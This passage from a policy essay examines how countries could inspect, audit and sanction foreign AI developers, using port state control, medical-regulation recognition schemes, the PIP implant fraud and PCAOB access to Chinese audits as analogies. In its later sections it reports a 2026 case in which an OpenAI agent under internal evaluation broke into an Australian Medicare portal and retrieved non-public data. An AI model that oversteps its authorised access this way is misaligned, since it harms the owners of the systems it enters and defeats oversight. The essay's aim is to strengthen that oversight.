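The Tokyo Memorandum, which governments in Asia and the Pacific signed in 1993, works similarly. Its *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* lists 15 treaties and protocols that members enforce, covering matters from fire safety to seafarers' employment contracts.

| | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 27, plus Russia, suspended since May 2022 | 22 |
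| Inspections | 16,474 | 35,546 |
| Share that found deficiencies | 60 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Detentions | 688 (4.18 per cent of inspections) | 1,255 (3.53 per cent) |
| Treatment of repeat offenders | 19 bans from the region's ports | Monthly public list of ships detained at least three times in a year; 52 ships in 2025 |

Members of a third agreement, around the Black Sea, made 5,117 inspections and had a detention rate of 6.78 per cent, their highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

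The Paris detention rate was 2.94 per cent in 2020 and has risen in each of the past two years. The Paris MoU sees the rise as a possible sign of falling standards, though it found no particular kind of fault behind it. But the rate would also rise if inspectors got better at picking out bad ships, so it is a poor measure of shipping safety.

The number of faults that inspectors report also depends on where they look. From September to November 2025, the two agreements ran a joint campaign on ballast water, which can carry harmful species between seas. Tokyo's members recorded three times as many ballast water faults in 2025 as in 2024, and the Paris figure rose from 965 to 1,591. The increases probably came from inspectors paying more attention to ships' ballast systems rather than from the systems decaying that quickly.

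### Whether inspections make ships safer

The most encouraging result comes from Sweden. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff used 4,080 records from 1996 to 2001, including 874 repeat inspections. After one inspection, inspectors reported 63 per cent fewer deficiencies at the next.

Repairs surely explain part of this fall, but the figure may overstate what the inspections achieved. Unlike the extra factory inspections in Gujarat, the Swedish ones were not random. Inspectors tend to choose ships that look bad, and a ship that looks unusually bad will on average look better months later even if nobody inspects it. The worst ships would also have dropped out of the comparison if their owners scrapped them or stopped sending them to Sweden.

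Mejia and colleagues later analysed 42,071 inspections by 18 countries in the Indian Ocean agreement between 2002 and 2009, and found that certain faults tend to persist. A ship with a fault in its safety or fire equipment at one inspection was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one at the next. Faults in how a company managed safety showed no clear tendency to persist, perhaps because they are easier to correct. An AI developer might similarly rewrite its policies soon after an inspection but take much longer to fix its monitoring.

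Fewer faults matter mainly if they lead to fewer accidents. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, combined 183,819 inspections from several agreements with six years of accident records. They could measure an effect of inspections on the probability of very serious accidents, but not of less serious ones.

Such effects are hard to measure because inspectors choose risky ships. Suppose that 3 per cent of risky ships and 1 per cent of safe ones would have an accident each year if nobody inspected them. Ports inspect 1,000 risky ships, which lowers their accident rate to 2 per cent, or 20 accidents, while 1,000 safe ships that nobody inspects have ten. Comparing the two groups would make inspection appear to double the accident rate, although it prevented ten accidents. Researchers can adjust for a ship's age, type and flag, but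 not for everything else that made an inspector suspicious.

Mejia and colleagues add that it is hard to identify the accidents an earlier inspection prevented. They also observe that most research tests whether ports choose the ships they will end up detaining, when ports should arguably look for the ships most likely to have accidents. Overall, there is decent evidence that ships have fewer faults after an inspection, and thinner evidence that this prevents accidents.

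### Uneven inspection and how owners avoid it

Ports can enforce the same treaties very differently. Knapp and Franses (2006) compared several regional agreements in *The Global View on Port State Control* and found that differences in the chance of detention reflected the port states and how they treated deficiencies, not necessarily the ships. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009) studied 26,515 inspections in the Indian Ocean region in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They attributed most of the differences between authorities to the kinds of ships that called at each authority's ports, although the place of inspection was still the third most important factor in detention, after the ship's age and classification society.

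Both studies could be right about the regions they covered. Recent figures from the Tokyo members suggest that inspectors do differ a good deal.

| Authority | Visiting ships inspected, 2025 | High-risk ships' share of inspections | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 per cent | 88 per cent | 8.52 per cent |
| China | 37 per cent | 49 per cent | 6.96 per cent |
| Australia | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 4.80 per cent |
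| Japan | 33 per cent | 42 per cent | 2.52 per cent |
| Peru | 63 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.39 per cent |
| Viet Nam | 40 per cent | 44 per cent | 0.10 per cent |

Singapore inspected only 494 of the 16,548 ships that visited, but it concentrated on high-risk ships, so it detained a larger share of those it inspected. It could also rely on its neighbours to inspect ships that it did not. Only two of the 22 members inspected more than half of the ships that visited them, but together the members inspected 66 per cent of the ships in the region.

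Viet Nam's low detention rate is harder to explain. High-risk ships made up a similar share of inspections in Viet Nam and China, but China detained ships about 70 times as often. In Australia, high-risk ships made up a far smaller share of inspections, yet it still detained ships nearly 50 times as often as Viet Nam. The high-risk category is broad, and the ships visiting Viet Nam may be in better condition than their risk profiles suggest, but differences between inspectors probably explain part of a gap this large.

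If ports differ this much, the owner of a bad ship has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Mejia and colleagues mention research on owners who may also switch flags or classification societies to avoid inspections. Other owners fly a flag that no state has given them. In 2025 the Tokyo members made 32 inspections of ships flying the flag of Sint Maarten, which has no international ship registry. The Paris MoU is also concerned about ships that may be unsafe and pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, because nobody can inspect them under the normal system. These reports show that owners have several ways to avoid inspection, but not how many use them.

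The agreements partly counter this by keeping records on companies as well as ships, so a company cannot escape its record merely by giving a ship a new flag. Since January 2026 the Tokyo MOU has also published quarterly lists of the best and worst companies.

### How an AI model would enter a port

The evidence on port state control comes from ships, so it applies to AI only by analogy. Port state control also differs from the plan by Trager and colleagues to certify states, because a port inspector examines the ship itself, regardless of how good its home government is.

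Officials can board a ship when it reaches port. If Larkfield, the fictional developer, ran its model in Virginia and a clinic in Nairobi used it over the internet, Kenyan officials would have nothing to inspect at the border. Kenya could instead define arrival in law as the first sale to a Kenyan customer, and count every new model or major change as another arrival. The law would also have to cover indirect sales, because a Dutch company could build Larkfield's model into medical software and sell it to the clinic without Larkfield selling anything in Kenya.

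Defining arrival would give Kenyan inspectors a reason to examine the model, but not the access they need. A port inspector can check whether a fire door closes, and faults in fire doors and similar openings are among the most common that Paris inspectors find. A Kenyan official could only send the model prompts, like any customer. To learn whether Larkfield monitors the agents it sells, inspectors would need access to its records or staff. Kenya could make that access a condition of sale, as the EU does, but Larkfield might decide that the Kenyan market was not worth it. A group of countries would have a better chance of getting access than Kenya alone.

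The countries would also need a common standard. Port inspectors enforce treaties that governments have already agreed to, so even China and Viet Nam, whose detention rates differ so much, are supposed to check ships against the same rules. No treaty defines a safe AI model. Members could start with the EU's code of practice, or agree on a few narrow requirements, such as keeping agents off the internet during hacking tests.

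### What detention would mean for a remote service

If Kenya blocked Larkfield's model, the measure would be closer to banning a ship from a port than to detaining it. A detained ship cannot earn money anywhere or sink at sea. Larkfield would lose its Kenyan sales, but its model would keep running everywhere else, along with any fault the inspectors had found.

The threat's force would depend on how many countries joined in. If ten members each provided 2 per cent of Larkfield's revenue, Kenya could threaten only that share alone, but all ten together could threaten 20 per cent. To join in, the other nine would have to trust Kenya's judgement, and they might reasonably refuse if inspectors varied as much as those in the Tokyo region.

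Detention is also a routine sanction. Paris members detain almost two ships a day, and an owner knows that the ship can leave once it is repaired. But a regulator would hesitate to cut off an AI model that hospitals relied on, and Larkfield would know it. Members could make the sanction more believable by narrowing it. For example, they could suspend only the model's ability to act on websites, and restore it once an inspector confirmed that Larkfield had fixed the monitoring. A hospital could then keep using the model to summarise records while its booking agent was out of service.

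### Who would inspect and who would keep the findings

The inspection game predicts that each country will wait for another to pay for inspections. Giving each member a fixed, fair share would help, because every member would know how many inspections it owed and the others could see whether it had done them. Members with little expertise could instead contribute money or staff to a neighbour's inspections, though the shipping agreements also train inspectors together so that weaker members improve.

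Joint campaigns would be easier to copy. For three months, inspectors in every member country could ask all developers the same questions about one subject, such as how they isolate agents during tests. The answers would be comparable across companies. Judging by the ballast water campaign, inspectors would probably also find faults they had overlooked.

The flag lists would transfer less well because there are so few developers. The Paris MoU rates a flag only after its ships have had at least 30 inspections in three years, and five developers inspected once a year would have a combined total of only 15. The members could count deployments instead. If they checked 20 of Larkfield's deployments a year, they would have 60 results after three years, and the Paris formula would put the company on the black list if it had more than eight failures. But the formula treats each inspection as independent,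 while Larkfield's deployments share managers and monitoring tools. One mistake could therefore cause many failures, and a place on either list would mean less for a developer than it does for a flag.

Ratings for private auditors could be more useful. When a national inspector found a fault in a model that a private auditor had already examined, the inspector could record whether the auditor should have noticed it. Developers could misuse the ratings to find a lenient auditor, but regulators could refuse audits from anyone with a poor record. Building up enough cases would take time. In shipping, the Paris MoU rates a classification society only after 60 inspections.

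Shared records of AI audits would need to be more confidential than shipping records, because they could include how to get past a model's safeguards. The public version could give the date, scope and result of each audit, while members with secure facilities could read the technical details.

The location of the database matters too. The Tokyo MOU keeps its database in Moscow, under the Russian transport ministry. Its link to the Paris database is "temporarily suspended", so inspectors in the two regions have lost one way to see each other's findings. The Tokyo members are working on a backup. Members of an AI agreement would be wise to keep full copies in several countries from the start, so that no single government could cut off the others' access.

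### Models that never arrive

An AI equivalent of port inspection would miss models that developers use only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Such a model never enters any country's market, but its agents can attack computers abroad, just as a tanker can leak off a country's coast without calling at its ports.

Members could respond by judging the company as well as the model, as the shipping agreements do. If Larkfield lost control of an internal agent, every member could treat its public models as high-risk and inspect them sooner. Members could also require any company that sold models in the region to let inspectors examine its internal deployments. A developer that earned a lot there would probably accept to protect its sales, but one that sold nothing and used its best models only for its own research would not have that incentive.

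Models that anyone can download are an even harder case. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can run copies on their own computers, and neither the developer nor an inspector can recall them. Inspectors could test the model after publication and warn the public about what they found. They could also order hosting companies in their countries to stop offering it, but that would not affect anyone who had already saved a copy. A ship that avoids European ports must still unload its cargo somewhere, and inspectors there may catch it, but people can keep using a downloaded model without ever presenting it for inspection.

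## Whether recognition and sanctions work across borders

An AI developer can sell worldwide from California. Other countries that want to check it must either rely on audits they did not conduct or find a sanction that hurts a company with few staff or assets there. Other industries have tried both. Regulators of medicines and medical devices have long relied on checks made elsewhere, with mixed results, and American officials spent more than a decade trying to inspect the work of auditors in China.

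### Inspections of medicine factories

In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they never fully implemented the agreement, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). EU and US inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year, even if it had an excellent record. The two sides amended the agreement in 2017, and this time each assessed the other's inspectors before relying on them.

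*U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assessed national medicines regulators in the EU. In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe its internal audits of these regulators. The auditors watched each country's inspectors at work in a factory and checked the regulator against 78 indicators, based on those of an international inspection scheme. The FDA then made its own assessment, for which it read sample inspection reports, training records, national laws and conflict-of-interest policies, and looked at how the regulator kept track of the factories it oversaw. A regulator could pass without copying the FDA's procedures, but it needed trained inspectors, adequate resources and the power to act on what they found.

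The EU had to assess only one American agency and finished in mid-2017, while the FDA had to assess each EU country separately. The FDA recognized the first eight that November, including the United Kingdom, according to *MRA*, an industry news notice. It recognized Germany in June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, in July. Almost five years passed between the first observed audits and the last recognition, although both sides already used very similar standards. The FDA didn't finish assessing the regulators of veterinary medicines until 29 May 2026, 28 years after the original agreement.

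The FDA recognizes some countries' medicine inspections for only some products. It accepts Malta's inspections of human medicines, except sterile or biological products, and Slovakia's only for certain ingredients of medicines taken by mouth, according to FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*. The agreement does not yet cover human vaccines. Governments could likewise start by recognizing AI audits only in part.

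Each side can still inspect any factory in the other's territory, though it expects to do so rarely, and it decides for itself how to respond to a bad report. If their inspectors disagree about a factory, they can compare findings and ask each other why. This requires sharing full reports, so Congress had to pass a law in 2012 that let the FDA give trade secrets to foreign governments without the company's consent, once the FDA had certified that those governments could protect them. Governments that want to share AI audits would probably need similar laws.

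Duplicate inspections are now the exception, and the FDA has moved inspectors to riskier factories in other parts of the world. But the FDA set no target for how many inspections to save and gives no count of those it saved. The two agencies' accounts also don't compare the quality of medicines before and after 2017. The best sign that standards have held is that the regulators keep extending the agreement. Since October 2025, following a pilot, national authorities in the EU have been able to rely case by case on FDA inspections in third countries such as India. This is evidence that the regulators trust each other's work, but not that medicines are safer.

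The agreement is also a weak precedent for recognising the audits that AI laws now require. Both sides recognise public inspectors, and a factory cannot choose which one visits. If the EU accepted a report under the Illinois act, it would be relying on an auditor that the developer picked.

### One audit for five regulators of medical devices

Medical device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share private auditors through the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which has run in full since 2017, after a three-year pilot. A manufacturer hires one auditing organisation, which checks the company against an international quality management standard and the specific rules of each participating country where it sells. A company that sells in all five can have one routine audit instead of five.

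The manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, which must be an organisation the regulators have approved. The regulators visit these organisations' offices to assess them and observe some of their audits. Auditors grade faults on a common scale from 1 to 5. If they find a grade 5 fault, more than two grade 4 faults, a public health threat or fraud, they must tell the regulators within five working days.

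Each regulator then makes its own decision. Canada has required a certificate from the programme for all but the lowest-risk devices since 2019. The FDA accepts the audit reports in place of its routine inspections, but sends its own inspectors when it suspects a particular problem. Australia uses the reports as evidence when deciding whether to allow a device onto its market. If one of the five regulators became lenient, the others could still reach stricter conclusions from the same reports.

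A single audit with a separate chapter for each jurisdiction would suit frontier AI better than full recognition. Larkfield, the fictional developer, could have one auditor examine its monitoring, internal agents and weight security. The auditor would add a chapter on the Illinois framework duties and another on systemic risk for the EU. Officials in both places would read the same evidence and apply their own laws, without first having to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

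The device programme is an easier case in one respect, because it covers how a company manages quality, and regulators review the riskier devices separately. As with the AI management certificates discussed earlier, a well-run company can still make a dangerous product. The regulators called their pilot a success because the auditors had met the programme's requirements, but that gives little evidence of whether patients were safer. When Canada made the programme compulsory, small manufacturers complained about the cost, and Canada eased the transition for them. A country that demands an audit has to consider whether the company will leave rather than pay for it.

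### The PIP breast implants

The worst outcome of recognition is that one weak auditor's approval gives a company access to every market. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants throughout the EU with certification from one notified body. EU law let a manufacturer choose any notified body in any member state, and other members had to accept the result. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, in 1997. A few years later, PIP began filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared.

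TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It never tested an implant or looked at the business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had staff hide the evidence before the auditors arrived. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually many ruptures. By then some 300,000 women in dozens of countries had the implants. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

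A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act if they saw signs that a device broke the rules. A French appeals court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The rules had allowed every EU country to rely on an audit that a dishonest company could prepare for.

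The more auditors a market accepts, the more likely it is that at least one is badly lenient. If each auditor independently has a 3 per cent chance of being badly lenient, the chance that at least one is lenient is about 14 per cent in a market that recognises five (1 − 0.97⁵) and about 91 per cent in a market that recognises 80 (1 − 0.97⁸⁰). A dishonest manufacturer will look for the lenient one.

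The EU still lets manufacturers choose and pay private certifiers, but it has tightened the rules around them. Since 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states have joined the national authority in assessing each certifier, so one lenient government can no longer approve a certifier alone. Under a regulation that took effect in May 2021, certifiers must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test product samples. Both requirements directly address how PIP escaped detection.

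The reform also made certifiers scarce. When the regulation took effect, authorities had approved only about 20 under the new rules, too few to review all the devices already on sale. In 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to get new certificates. Although frontier AI has far fewer products, it also has far fewer qualified auditors, so governments that jointly set strict entry rules for them should expect similar delays.

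The closest AI equivalent of PIP hiding its silicone would be a developer giving its auditor a different model from the one it sells. An agreement should therefore require auditors to confirm which model customers get, and let any member ask for a surprise check. It should also require experts from other members to help approve each auditor, as the EU now does.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit files

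The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms. For well over a decade, China refused to let it inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Chinese companies could still sell shares in New York, so American investors relied on audits the board could not check. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million in sales.

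In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. The PCAOB formally found in December 2021 that China was blocking its inspections, and in March 2022 the Commission began publishing the names of the companies affected. By the autumn it had named more than 150.

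That August, China's securities regulator and finance ministry agreed to let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see the complete working papers and interview the firms' staff. More than 30 PCAOB employees spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing whether China would honor the agreement. In December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained full access for the first time, which halted the countdown to delisting. Congress then shortened that countdown from three years to two, so that a new refusal would have consequences sooner.

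The inspectors reviewed eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. In seven of them, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB found such failures in about 40 per cent of all the audits it reviewed that year. The Chinese sample was small, and the inspectors chose it partly for risk, so the true rate among Chinese audits may have been lower. A poor audit also does not mean that the company's accounts were false. Still, the results suggest that it is risky to accept foreign audits that nobody is allowed to re-examine. In November 2023 the PCAOB also imposed fines of $7.9 million in cases against three Chinese firms and four individuals, so it was able to sanction Chinese firms as well as inspect them.

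### Why the threat of delisting worked

Chinese companies wanted American investors' money and could not easily raise it elsewhere. The Chinese government wanted them to have it too, so the threat of losing it put pressure on the government that was blocking the inspections as well as on the companies. If only the accounting firms had faced penalties, they would have had to choose between American and Chinese law, and would probably have obeyed the government that could arrest their staff.

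The threat was also believable because the Commission had to stop trading once the PCAOB had found for enough years that it could not inspect, even if investors complained. The delay gave the two governments time to negotiate, and China knew exactly what would end the threat. The PCAOB was already inspecting firms in dozens of other countries under the same standards, so its request to China was not unusual.

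Even so, access came 20 years after Congress created the PCAOB. Some of the most sensitive companies also avoided the new inspections. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A state can give up a few companies' foreign income if it values their secrets more, and it may well make the same choice about its best AI models.

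Few other governments can make such a strong threat. The United States has the world's largest stock market, and Chinese companies needed it. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, and most of the others are in China, so the countries that want access to these developers usually have less to offer.

### What a smaller market can threaten

A developer that expects to lose access to a market if it refuses an audit will compare its profit there with the cost of letting auditors in. Suppose Larkfield makes $15 million a year in each of ten medium-sized countries, and each country demands its own evaluation at a cost to Larkfield of $20 million a year. Larkfield would do better to leave all ten. If the countries accepted one shared evaluation, Larkfield would pay $20 million to keep $150 million. Recognition can therefore make a market-access condition work for countries that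 could not enforce it alone, provided that all ten would shut Larkfield out if it refused.

Technology companies have withheld services before. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news for its Australian users for about a week over a law that would make it pay publishers, and the government amended the law. It began a similar block in Canada in August 2023 and was still blocking news there two years later. In November 2026 Google warned that an Australian internet safety bill could cut off under-18s from Gmail, according to a headline carried with iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. A company may withhold a service to discourage other countries from copying a rule, even if leaving costs it more than obeying.

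A developer's government may also side with it against foreign regulators. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the US government had already criticised Australia for banning children under 16 from social media. If the United States retaliated with tariffs, they would cost Australia far more than any fine on a developer would bring in. The United States could also stop a developer from showing its model's weights to foreign auditors, citing national security much as China did to protect its audit files.

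Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, goes further and argues that countries without frontier developers have misjudged what they can achieve. No international instrument, he thinks, can bind an American government that considers control over its AI industry strategically necessary. In his view, these countries should concentrate on how people and companies use AI within their borders. He is probably right that Australia cannot make OpenAI train its models differently against Washington's wishes. But OpenAI's own agents can reach Australian computers from abroad, and rules about how Australians use AI would not stop them.

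In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala warns that strict rules may also drive developers to countries with fewer restrictions. He wants governments to recognise one another's core safety standards and to grant market access only to companies with auditable records of how they train and test their models. Because this condition would apply where a model is sold rather than where it is trained, a developer that moved abroad would still have to meet it to sell there. The records would be useful evidence for foreign regulators, but the PIP case is a reason not to accept them without the right to check them.

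### The agent in the Medicare portal

In 2026, Australia had to depend on the records of a foreign developer, OpenAI. The company was running an internal evaluation in which an agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models had to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance programme. The article, which draws on documents released to parliament, gives the following dates in Australian time.

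| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
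| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| 19 September | By now the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute know |

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident unacceptable, and complained to Altman about the weeks-long delay between discovery and notification. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal*.

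The email came 83 days after the break-in. A rule like the FRONTIER Act's, which would give developers 72 hours to report a loss of control, could have removed nearly all of the 29 days after OpenAI recorded the incident. It could have done little about the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in. Shortening that period would have required someone to check whether the company was monitoring its agents during tests. An auditor in California could have done that on Australia's behalf if Australia had been entitled to the audit report.

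Australia's own officials contributed to the delay, and the government's systems had not detected the intrusion. Many other countries may be no better prepared. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### What Australia could do without an audit law

Some of the most useful measures required nothing from OpenAI. Australia ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The minister responsible for the portal, which was also an old system, asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. The country's signals intelligence agency helped with a forensic investigation. These steps protect Australia from every developer's agents,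 including those of companies that would never respond to its inquiries, but they don't help it predict what a developer will do next.

Criminal law was less useful. Australia prohibits computer intrusion, but a prosecutor would have trouble prosecuting a break-in that no person intended. Head Topics, a news aggregator, reported in *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* that the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty.

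In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Such an offence would not require proof of intent. It would also give developers a reason to hire good auditors even if no law required it, since a thorough audit would be evidence of reasonable steps. Courts would have to avoid treating every favourable report as a defence, or developers would choose auditors likely to give them one.

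The proposed duties would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. The planned regulator could penalise a company that refused independent checks or did not report incidents quickly, and officials said the AI Safety Institute would assess the models. Piper Alderman lists security controls at every stage of development and deployment among the duties. A duty worded that way could cover internal agents such as the one in the Medicare case.

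A fine works only if Australia can collect it. American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties, so the regulator would have to collect from assets or income in Australia. OpenAI has customers there. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) also mentions its involvement in a data-centre project near Sydney, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with the government. A developer with no customers or projects in Australia could ignore the fine. Australia could then tell local companies not to buy that developer's service, but it could not stop the developer's agents from visiting Australian websites.

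OpenAI and Anthropic support at least one legal duty. In October they told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report data breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting is now at their discretion, according to *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Neither company gives up much by agreeing to report what it already knows. Giving the institute access to unreleased models and monitoring records would be a harder test of their goodwill. The government does not plan to introduce its bill until 2027.

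Australia may also lack the people to use that access. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified evaluators in the government's plan would come from. One option is to share evaluators with other countries. Australia already belongs to the single audit programme for medical devices, and it could propose a similar programme for AI to Canada and Japan, which also have no leading developer. The three countries could approve a few auditors together, ask each developer for one audit and read the same full report. Each country would still decide for itself whether to let the developer sell there.
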